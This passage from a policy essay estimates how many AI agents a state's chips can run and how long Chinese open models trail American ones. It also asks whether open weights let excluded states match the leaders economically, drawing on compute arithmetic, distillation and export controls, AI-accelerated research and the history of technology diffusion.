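An agent writing 100 tokens a second would thus use 470 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Horinger's 105,000 Ascend 910Cs can each read 3.2 terabytes a second. If they work in groups of 384, with one copy of the model per group, reading the weights takes 13% of their bandwidth. The rest is enough for about 620,000 agents if the chips waste none of it. They would waste some, but speculative decoding would offset part of the loss by producing several tokens each time the chips read from memory.

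#### Counting what agents read

Accounting for the text that agents read changes the estimate much more. The median turn in SemiAnalysis's sessions wrote only 444 tokens. A server can reuse stored results for text it has already processed, which made up at most 95% of the input in these sessions. Even at 95%, it would have to process 7,100 new tokens per turn, or 16 for every token written. Only 6% of Horinger's 78 million tokens a second would then be agents' output, enough for about 46,000 agents. The true number could be higher, since chips usually process input more efficiently than they generate output.

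Tests with the recorded sessions gave similar results. On eight B300s, SemiAnalysis found that total output stopped rising once about eight sessions were running at the same time. The server ran out of memory for cached data and had to keep reprocessing long prompts. Later set-ups in vLLM's guide ran 48 sessions on 16 AMD chips by moving cached data to ordinary server memory. One to three agents per chip is therefore a reasonable range.

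Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that three to five Ascends match one B300 for running models. At four Ascends per B300, Horinger's 113,000 chips are equivalent to about 28,000 B300s.

| Method | Agents at Horinger |
|---|---|
| Calculation limit, 50 billion active parameters | 1.6 million |
| Calculation limit, K3 | 780,000 |
| Memory bandwidth limit, K3 with long context | 620,000 |
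| Calculation limit, K3, including what agents read | 46,000 |
| Scaled from tests with recorded sessions | 28,000 to 85,000 |

Tens of thousands of coding agents is therefore a much better estimate than a million. The number could be several times higher for agents that read little and write a lot, such as those working on a mathematical proof. By the same arithmetic, a state with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run about 570 coding agents.

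### Compute as a workforce

Lennart Heim applied this kind of calculation to national power in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He compared AI systems to "virtual employees", like remote colleagues one has never met, and argued that a country's compute determines how many it can employ in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Heim put the American advantage in compute at roughly ten to one and concluded that the United States could deploy proportionally more of them, even if Chinese models became just as good.

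Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make it in large numbers or try out many new designs. Similarly, China can gather enough chips to train a competitive model and still have too few to run it widely at home or sell it abroad. Heim's own figures for the two countries' shares of world compute are nearer six to one than ten to one, but the argument works with either ratio.

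*GATE* (2025), an economic model, distinguishes two effects of more effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. It increases the number of "digital workers" available for tasks that AI can already do and the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Two states with the same model weights start with the same range of tasks, but the one with more chips has more digital workers to do them. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which models a leader and a follower, likewise finds that better efficiency can close a gap in capabilities without closing the gap in deployment.

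However, a given number of agents is not equivalent to the same number of employees. An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, and may finish some tasks much faster. Moonshot reports that K3 took about two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result that would take an experienced researcher one or two weeks. Moonshot chose that example, and the same agent may fail at something an office assistant finds easy.

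#### From nine to one to seventeen to one

Parrack extended Heim's argument in October 2026 while considering whether the United States could afford to slow its AI research for safety reasons. Parrack starts from an American advantage of nine to one in compute. If both countries have equally good models and use the same share of their compute to run them, the United States can run nine times as many AI workers.

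The ratio rises if China devotes half its compute to research and the United States only matches that amount. With China's total as one unit, each country spends half a unit on research, and the compute left for running models is:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17 to 1

The United States could have a seventeen-to-one advantage if it chose to limit its research to China's level, but American companies don't do this at present. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. If the whole United States did the same while China spent half of its compute that way, the ratio of compute left for running models would be 9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or about seven to one.

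A small state that downloads its models can use all its chips to run them, because other countries have already paid for the research. If it had 1% of American compute and Americans used 60% of theirs for research, it would have one AI worker for every 40 in the United States, instead of one for every 100.

### Buying better answers with more compute

Even when two states' models are equally good at any single task, a state can spend extra compute on one hard problem and get an answer that a single run would rarely find. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot treats compute used after a model's release as a second way of improving results, alongside bigger models and more data. vLLM warns people testing K3 that a low score is more often caused by the model running out of tokens for reasoning than by wrong answers.

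One example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken a single agent about 100 years even if it could have done every part itself.

Large numbers of agents help most when a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof. If each attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

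1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one state can run 900 attempts at a problem and another, with a ninth of the compute, can run only 100. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 100 chance of success, the first state is almost certain to solve the problem and the second has a 63% chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first state has a 59% chance of solving it and the second just under 10%. The advantage in compute therefore matters more on harder problems. Real agents can do better than this by sharing what they learn, or worse if they all make the same mistake.

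The smaller state can also keep trying for longer. With the same model and a ninth of the compute, it could make as many attempts in 33 days as its rival made in 88 hours. A month's delay may hardly matter for a mathematical proof but could be decisive in a fast-moving conflict.

If OpenAI's agents used about as much compute as K3's coding sessions, 10,000 of them would need between 3,300 and 10,000 B300s. China has that many chips, and a rich Gulf state could rent them for four days. But neither could simply repeat the result with K3.1 Pro, which is much weaker in science than OpenAI's best models. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents started from a human idea, and the result is weaker evidence of what compute alone can achieve.

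### Smaller models and cheaper tokens

One reply to Heim is that running a model of a given quality soon takes very little hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the world's best models within a year or less. A government would find it very hard to keep such cards out of another country. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates from 2026, but they measure how far open models trail closed ones (six to seven months in hacking, for example), not how small a model can be.

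More recently, in July 2026, DeepSeek released an updated version of V4 Flash, the smaller of its two main models. According to DeepSeek, Flash now substantially outperforms April's preview of the larger V4 Pro on several coding and agent tests. Cunningham estimates that the same chips can process about 3.5 times as many tokens with Flash as with Pro. A state with a fixed number of chips could therefore have more than tripled the amount of AI it ran in three months, at least for work resembling those tests.

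The best open models have been getting larger, though. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.5, and no consumer card can hold a model that size. An ordinary server with enough memory can, but Featherless, which sells access to models, calculates that the server would generate at most 11 tokens a second. That is fast enough for jobs left running overnight but too slow for an agent. A state that relies on consumer hardware will therefore have to use models well behind the best open ones.

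Cheaper tokens, like cheaper training, help the leader too, so they don't change the ratio between countries or help a country out-produce the United States. But they can give a follower enough capacity for its own needs. A country that needs AI to handle its tax forms may soon be able to do so with a few servers, however many the United States has.

### Huawei chips and foreign hosts

China's own chips also compare better with Nvidia's at running models than at training them. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about three times the output of Huawei's 950DT when running a model, but eight to ten times when training one. H100-equivalents, which measure calculation, therefore understate the capacity of Huawei's newest chips to run models by about half. The GB300 and 950DT use about the same electricity per token generated.

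DeepSeek already relies on Huawei's chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a leaked talk with investors, DeepSeek's founder said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that these could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if most of the work went to Flash. Demand from DeepSeek's paying customers is probably 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. All these token counts include the text the models read.

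Sixteen thousand Ascend 950s equal only about 8,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. A medium-sized country could therefore run a service the size of DeepSeek's paid one for its people with a very small share of the world's chips. But the 16,000-chip estimate leaves out DeepSeek's free chat service, and the country would need many more chips if most of its office workers used agents all day.

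States can also avoid owning chips altogether by buying tokens from a foreign host. Moonshot charges $3 for a million tokens of new input, $0.30 for input the server has already stored, and $15 for output. Competition hadn't lowered those prices by July 30, when SemiAnalysis found that none of the companies selling K3 through OpenRouter charged less than $3 and $15. A typical coding session in SemiAnalysis's records had 65 turns. If the server reuses 95% of the input, the cost of each turn and of the session is:

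134,900 × $0.30 ÷ 10⁶ + 7,100 × $3 ÷ 10⁶ + 444 × $15 ÷ 10⁶ ≈ $0.07

65 × $0.07 ≈ $4.50

A government with $1 billion a year could buy about 600,000 such sessions a day without building anything. The same session would cost about $28 if the server had to reprocess all the earlier text each time, so the price depends heavily on how well the host stores that text.

Token buyers depend on the host even more than companies that rent chips do. The host sees the text of every request and can refuse service at any time. It can also run short of capacity, as Moonshot did when it paused new subscriptions after launching K3. An excluded state could spread its purchases over several hosts through intermediaries, which would be harder for outsiders to spot than renting a large cluster. Bought tokens are therefore a reasonable way to do everyday work but a poor basis for a service that has to keep running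 during a dispute with the host's government.

### How much the extra agents are worth

A country with nine times as many AI agents rarely gets nine times as much of what it wants. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes a laboratory's AI research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If the same relationship held at larger ratios, nine times the compute would make research about three times as fast.

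Other work divides more easily. Nine times as many agents can translate nine times as many documents or answer that many more calls, until the documents or calls run out. After that, the extra agents have to do something less valuable. People may also limit the output, since they have to decide what the agents should do and check any work that a computer can't check.

These limits help a state with few chips, because it can give its agents the most useful jobs first. They help least in direct contests. For example, a company that has to find software flaws before its attackers do can keep benefiting from more agents long after the ordinary work has run out.

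## What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Open models have trailed closed ones by only months for several years, even though the leading closed developers have far more compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that Chinese models hadn't fallen further behind because the gap in compute hadn't grown much. If that is right, the lag could change when the compute gap does, or when followers lose access to the leaders' work. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening.

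### Models that developers keep back

Published lags compare only models that outsiders can use. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's staff had been using it, possibly in an earlier version, since February 24, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, to the public on June 9, so it had this level of AI for 105 days before its rivals could buy access to it.

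The same July analysis shows how much counting a restricted model can lengthen the estimated lag. Kimi K3, then new, scored about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, a level that American models had passed about five months earlier. The analysis put Mythos Preview, the restricted model, at 161. On their current trend, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months.

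Chinese progress has since been faster than that on at least one measure. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index, so K3.1 Pro must have overtaken the original Fable 5 when K3.1 Pro launched in October. That launch came six and a half months after the Mythos Preview announcement. However, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index's weight when K3 came out, and Kimi models are strongest at this kind of work. Chinese models may still trail Mythos Preview in other areas.

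Restricting a model also leaves less for rivals to distil. Until June, a Chinese company couldn't open an account and collect Mythos Preview's answers, so it had to learn from weaker models. Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting, which is a reason for companies not to hold models back for long. But a company may accept that loss if the model is dangerous to release or especially useful for its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out from OpenAI's own data that it also has a stronger unreleased model.

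### When AI does AI research

The more research AI can do, the more a company gains from having extra chips to run it. By Parrack's estimate, a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so speed grows roughly as the square root of compute, and a company would need about four times as much compute to go twice as fast.

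A simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, leads to the same relationship. It treats labour (L, from people and AI) and compute for experiments (C) as equally important:

speed of research ∝ √L × √C

If labour stays the same and compute rises 3.5-fold, research becomes 1.9 times as fast. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula that gives labour slightly more weight and gets 1.8. The advantage could be larger if the company also used its extra chips to run more AI researchers. With 3.5 times as much of both inputs, the formula gives 3.5 times the speed. Parrack's estimate is lower because research is hard to divide among many workers.

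Even the lower figure would make the lag grow every year if followers had to work alone. Suppose two companies start level and one does research 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the slower company has reached the point where the leader was after 6.3 months:

12 ÷ 1.9 = 6.3 months

The slower company is then 5.7 months behind, and after two years it is more than 11 months behind. The real lag hasn't grown like this, presumably because followers copy and distil the leaders' work. The lag will stay steady only as long as copying and distillation keep offsetting the leaders' faster research.

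#### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in the previous year, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

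If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have much more than doubled its researchers' effective labour. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, so Cotra reckons that methods had to improve two to three times as fast. By the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the labour multiple is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

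Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration would affect the lag differently. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of it, because the company would also have expanded its research compute. In that case, a follower with equally good models but few chips couldn't match Anthropic's pace. The forum user nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when it adopted this method in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. That would be a one-off gain, and Chinese companies could get it too.

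Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It is also unclear how far the acceleration can go. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views, but that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. A follower with fewer chips would probably face that shortage first.

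### What OpenAI's loss data add

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, or their error in predicting text, also suggests that progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code.

Loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do because it leaves out later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became much more capable. The slow decline in loss before 2026 therefore makes the recent acceleration look larger than the change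 in overall progress.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of general capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that measurement error partly explains the shape of the curve, though he doubts it.

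The finding is even weaker evidence about OpenAI's rivals, since all 13 models are OpenAI's. A Chinese company could have sped up just as much. Its published loss might not show whether it did, because loss also depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens.

The lag also depends on why OpenAI accelerated. gw suggests that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, and cites Spud, a model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should start falling more slowly again. Chinese companies might still struggle to copy the result, because they would need enough chips for training runs of the same size.

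### The nine-month forecast

In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the best Chinese models, then about three to six months behind the best American ones, would fall nine months behind if they lost all access to distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, takes this estimate from the news site The Information. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, had linked the nine-month figure to export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation.

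Anthropic and OpenAI have tried much harder to stop distillation since September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The nine-month figure is close to the ten months calculated earlier for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and no distillation. Both figures involve a lot of guesswork, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

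Chinese companies are also losing access to compute. The United States cracked down on chip smuggling about a year ago, which made renting chips abroad more popular, and the November rule now restricts rental too. Moonshot is especially exposed because it got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital for training Kimi K3. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate before the November rule and assumed only the loss of distillation. Losing rented chips as well could push the lag beyond nine months.

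#### Reasons to doubt it

A nine-month lag might not be much of a change, since Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency in November that the American lead was already six to nine months.

Gul (2026) expects China to cope better, arguing in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, so the country would stay near the frontier even if one or two failed. Gul's best example is Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter. This shows that Chinese companies can train a popular model without Nvidia, but popularity also depends on price, so it doesn't show that they can keep up with the strongest American models.

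Parekh also warns against assuming that the restrictions will finish off Chinese companies, which have often responded to shortages by becoming more efficient. They can still use domestic chips, lease foreign ones through intermediaries and pay for training data. Using domestic chips depends on Huawei's limited output, and leasing foreign ones depends on weak enforcement.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3%. A small percentage can still represent a long lag. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scored 3.4% below the estimate for Mythos Preview, yet the trend in July implied that Chinese models would not match it until March 2027. Trends also depend on the index. When K3 came out, the trend on Artificial Analysis's index implied that Chinese models would overtake American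 ones in late 2027, but the trend on Epoch AI's index implied that they would never catch up.

A lag of about nine months is plausible if the restrictions hold, but that estimate is closer to an informed guess than to a forecast from a tested model. The lag would affect excluded states indirectly, by making them wait longer for good open models, because most of those come from the Chinese companies that are losing access.

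### What could shorten the lag

A breakthrough that is cheap to copy could help followers more than leaders. Reasoning models are an example, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out that another one could let companies make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. But companies don't always get the full benefit of an idea right away. If nostalgebraist is right, even Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training about a year later than OpenAI did.

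Theft could end the lag much more suddenly. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of an AI system able to do research better than people would erase the American lead. As evidence of weak security, Harjas notes that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. The break-in doesn't show that Hacktron could have copied a model's weights, but it makes such a theft more plausible.

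A thief with fewer chips than the leader would find it hard to keep up. Under the square-root rule, a thief with 3.5 times less compute would be almost six months behind again after a year if it couldn't steal or copy anything more. With nine times less, it would do research at a third of the leader's speed and be eight months behind. A theft could still be decisive if a few months at the frontier were enough to develop a weapon or break into important systems.

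#### A voluntary slowdown

The leaders could also choose to slow down for safety reasons. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and then move some of it away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, the share spent on that research falls from 64% to 19%. If a leader with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese company made this cut, and the Chinese company kept spending 64%, the ratio of their research compute would be:

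3.5 × 19 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.04

The leader's speed advantage would be almost gone, and the Chinese company could then catch up by copying and distillation, but it would run out of things to copy as it approached the frontier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

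Parrack thinks a slowdown might delay the United States only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might prevent some of these delays. The companies could also use the time to protect their weights and methods, which would make a sudden loss of the lead less likely.

If the leaders agree to limits, the effect on the lag depends on what they limit. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, so companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. A follower might then match the leaders' pretraining loss and still have a weaker finished model.

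#### Open models that help their own makers

Followers can also use their own models to speed up research. K3 and Fable 5 did best on KernelBench, a test of writing the low-level code that makes calculations run efficiently on AI chips. Moonshot can use K3 to run its experiments with less chip time, which is especially useful to a company short of chips. Anyone else can download the model and do the same.

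This would help followers keep up, but probably not catch up. In Cotra's model, a company that doubles its research labour without adding compute works 1.4 times as fast. A leader with ten times the labour, Cotra's guess for Anthropic, works 3.2 times as fast. A state that only downloads finished models gains nothing from this until it has a research programme to speed up.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

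The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when models improve faster. One way to measure ability is to take the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time and see how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but doubles about every three and a half for more recent models. The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks are than the follower's at each rate.

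| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |

If the leader's model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, a follower's model that is six months behind can manage tasks of nearly nine hours at the slower rate but only about five hours at the faster one. How much this gap matters depends on the work. Both models can draft a letter, but perhaps only the leader's can find and fix a fault that takes an engineer two days.

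Faster progress by the leader can also make the published lag misleading, because the lag measures only how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In July, Anthropic's models were gaining about 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot's about 14. At those rates, if Moonshot were five months behind Anthropic, it would need nine months to gain the 10 or so points separating them. By then, Anthropic would have gained almost 19 more.

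## Whether open weights give excluded states economic parity

A state that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and has the chips to run it can use it to write software and translate documents within days. Calling open weights an equaliser for this reason can mean three different things: that they make a state better off than it was, that they let it keep pace with the leading states, or that they give it a share of the profits from AI.

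A state can gain in one of these ways and lose in another. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units of output a year and download the same model, but one has ten times as many chips. The model adds 100 units a year in the country with fewer chips and 1,000 in the other. The country with fewer chips has doubled its output, but it now produces less than a fifth as much as the other. If it also pays 60 of its 100 new units to foreign chip sellers, most of its gain goes abroad.

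Open weights very likely make a state better off. It can do its most valuable AI work with even a few chips, and it can keep using the model if other countries turn against it. Users of a closed model can lose access. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. BCG reports that Anthropic therefore had to suspend the model for every customer. Keeping pace with the leaders is much harder, and earlier technologies show why.

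### How earlier technologies spread

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) studies 25 technologies in 139 countries, from eighteenth-century spinning machinery to the internet. It plots each country's use of a technology over time, adjusted for the size of its economy. The curves have roughly the same shape everywhere, but they are further to the right for countries that started later and lower for countries that use the technology less. From these shifts, the paper estimates how many years each technology took to arrive in a country and how intensively the country then used it.

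The table shows some of their estimates, with the intensities converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Typical intensity of use, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machinery | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
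| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Technologies took an average of 42 years to reach a country, but newer ones arrived much sooner, and the lag shrank most in poor countries. Over the same two centuries, countries grew further apart in how intensively they used the technologies. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47% as intensively as Western ones. The estimates adjust for the size of the economy, so a country doesn't count as a light user merely because it is poor.

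In 1820, average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in how technology spread accounted for about 75% of the increase. The late arrival of technology explained a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained it in the twentieth.

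Only about 65% of Comin and Mestieri's country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise results, and their published paper offers no explanation for why intensity of use diverged. In slides from 2014, they suggested that people learn to get the most out of a technology by using it, so countries that use it less also learn less. Geography hadn't changed enough to explain the trend, and institutions had become more alike.

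Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they reach other countries within hours. This nearly eliminates the arrival lag, the kind of delay that mattered most in the nineteenth century. Open weights have much less effect on how intensively countries use the model, which depends on chips, electricity and people who know how to use it.

#### An exception for digital technology?

Newer data seem more encouraging. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the study to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They found that developing countries roughly matched or exceeded advanced ones in mobile networks, with intensities of 110% for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* attributes such results partly to lower infrastructure costs and cheap smartphones, which should help AI spread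 too.

But the mobile network data count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. For digital technologies measured by devices or users, the gap is as large as before. By the same estimates, developing countries' intensity is about 43% for mobile phones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers. Published weights are more like network coverage, since they are available to almost everyone and their availability is weak evidence of how much anyone uses them.

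### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during a quarter. It starts from data on its own software and adjusts for devices not covered by that data. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the latest estimates cover 147 economies. The figures below, for the second quarter of 2026, come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

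| Country or group | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Global South | 16.2% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

IT之家 reports 70.1% for the Emirates, but this matches the previous quarter's figure and may be out of date. Either way, the country is far ahead of the United States.

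The gap in AI use between North and South has grown from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6. The ratio has stayed just under 1.8 to one, so use is growing at about the same proportional rate in each group.

Most of the gap arises before anyone opens an AI app. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the two groups on what people need in order to use AI. In the North, 90% of people have internet access and 70% have basic digital skills, compared with 66% and 48% in the South. If these percentages refer to roughly the same populations, the share of digitally skilled people who use AI is:

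North: 27.5 ÷ 70.1 = 39%

South: 15.4 ÷ 48.2 = 32%

Among people with the necessary skills, then, the ratio falls to 1.2 to one. Better or cheaper models would do little for the rest.

AI use also rises with income. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of the company's Claude models, found in September 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person typically had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its use per person. Use is thus less unequal than income, although it's unclear how far this holds for other companies' models.

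A country can use AI heavily without hosting much of the hardware, as South Korea does. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that South Korea had no major publicly known site with AI chips in operation. Koreans use chips in other countries through foreign services. An excluded state might lose those services, so it can't assume it could match South Korea's adoption without its own chips.

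#### Where Chinese models are popular

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025, according to BCG. BCG expects them to appeal especially to countries that already rely on Chinese trade and construction, and China is now the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) found DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran, and growing in much of Africa.

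Several of those countries have limited access to American AI services, which makes them the closest examples of excluded states. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia. Exclusion evidently hasn't stopped ordinary people from taking up AI. But many of DeepSeek's users presumably reach it through the company's own free service, so they depend on a Chinese host just as Koreans depend on American ones.

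### Ding's argument about great powers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that the country that invents a technology often isn't the one that gains most from it. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. He argues that a great power pulls ahead when it spreads such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. To do that, it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

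*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the historical cases in Ding's book. Germany made the most celebrated advances in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses of all kinds adopted computers more widely.

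Some reviewers thought the theory left out too much. Drezner objected that it can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Kang offered a simpler explanation, that Japan failed to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding replied that Japan had been a real challenger, with total output reaching 71% of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China now.

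#### The evidence on China

Ding (2023) applied the theory to China in testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure a country's ability to invent and those that measure its ability to spread inventions. China's average world rank was 13.8 for inventing, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading inventions, compared with America's 26.9.

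Other figures in the testimony support the same conclusion. In 2018, over 85% of American companies used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. The United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–2021, while China had 29. Ding accepted that China had done very well in a few areas, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail.

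Most of these data predate ChatGPT. Ding also told the senators that Chinese language models were years behind. They are now months behind, but that is progress in invention, and it doesn't show that Chinese businesses have become better at using what the labs produce.

Recent evidence on use is mixed. BCG projected that China, with about 17% of the world's people, would process over half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. If that is right, China processed them with roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute plus what its companies rent abroad, which suggests that many of the tokens came from small, cheap models. According to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, only a small fraction of China's 140 trillion tokens a day could come from OpenRouter, where foreign developers account for much of the demand. Most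 of the rest is therefore probably domestic use, but token counts don't measure whether the work was useful.

China's enthusiasm for OpenClaw, a free program for building personal AI agents, is another example. Fortune (2026) describes engineers helping crowds install it on their laptops. CFR, an American think tank, cites an estimate of 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March 2026. Since China has about four times as many people, the United States still had more than twice as many copies per person.

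There is less evidence about ordinary companies. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that the leading Chinese models had fewer regular users than the American ones, but noted that usage is hard to measure because open models can be downloaded. Many Chinese companies forbid staff to put internal data into any cloud AI service and prefer to run models on their own premises, according to Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*. Cloud adoption, one of Ding's main indicators, may therefore understate how much AI Chinese companies use. Small businesses that can't afford a server can't run models on their own premises.

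The Chinese government wants AI agents and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by the end of the decade. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls these targets vague and hard to measure. China has done well at getting consumers and developers to try AI, but nobody has shown that it has fixed the problem Ding described, AI's slower spread through ordinary businesses.

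### Two economies with the same model

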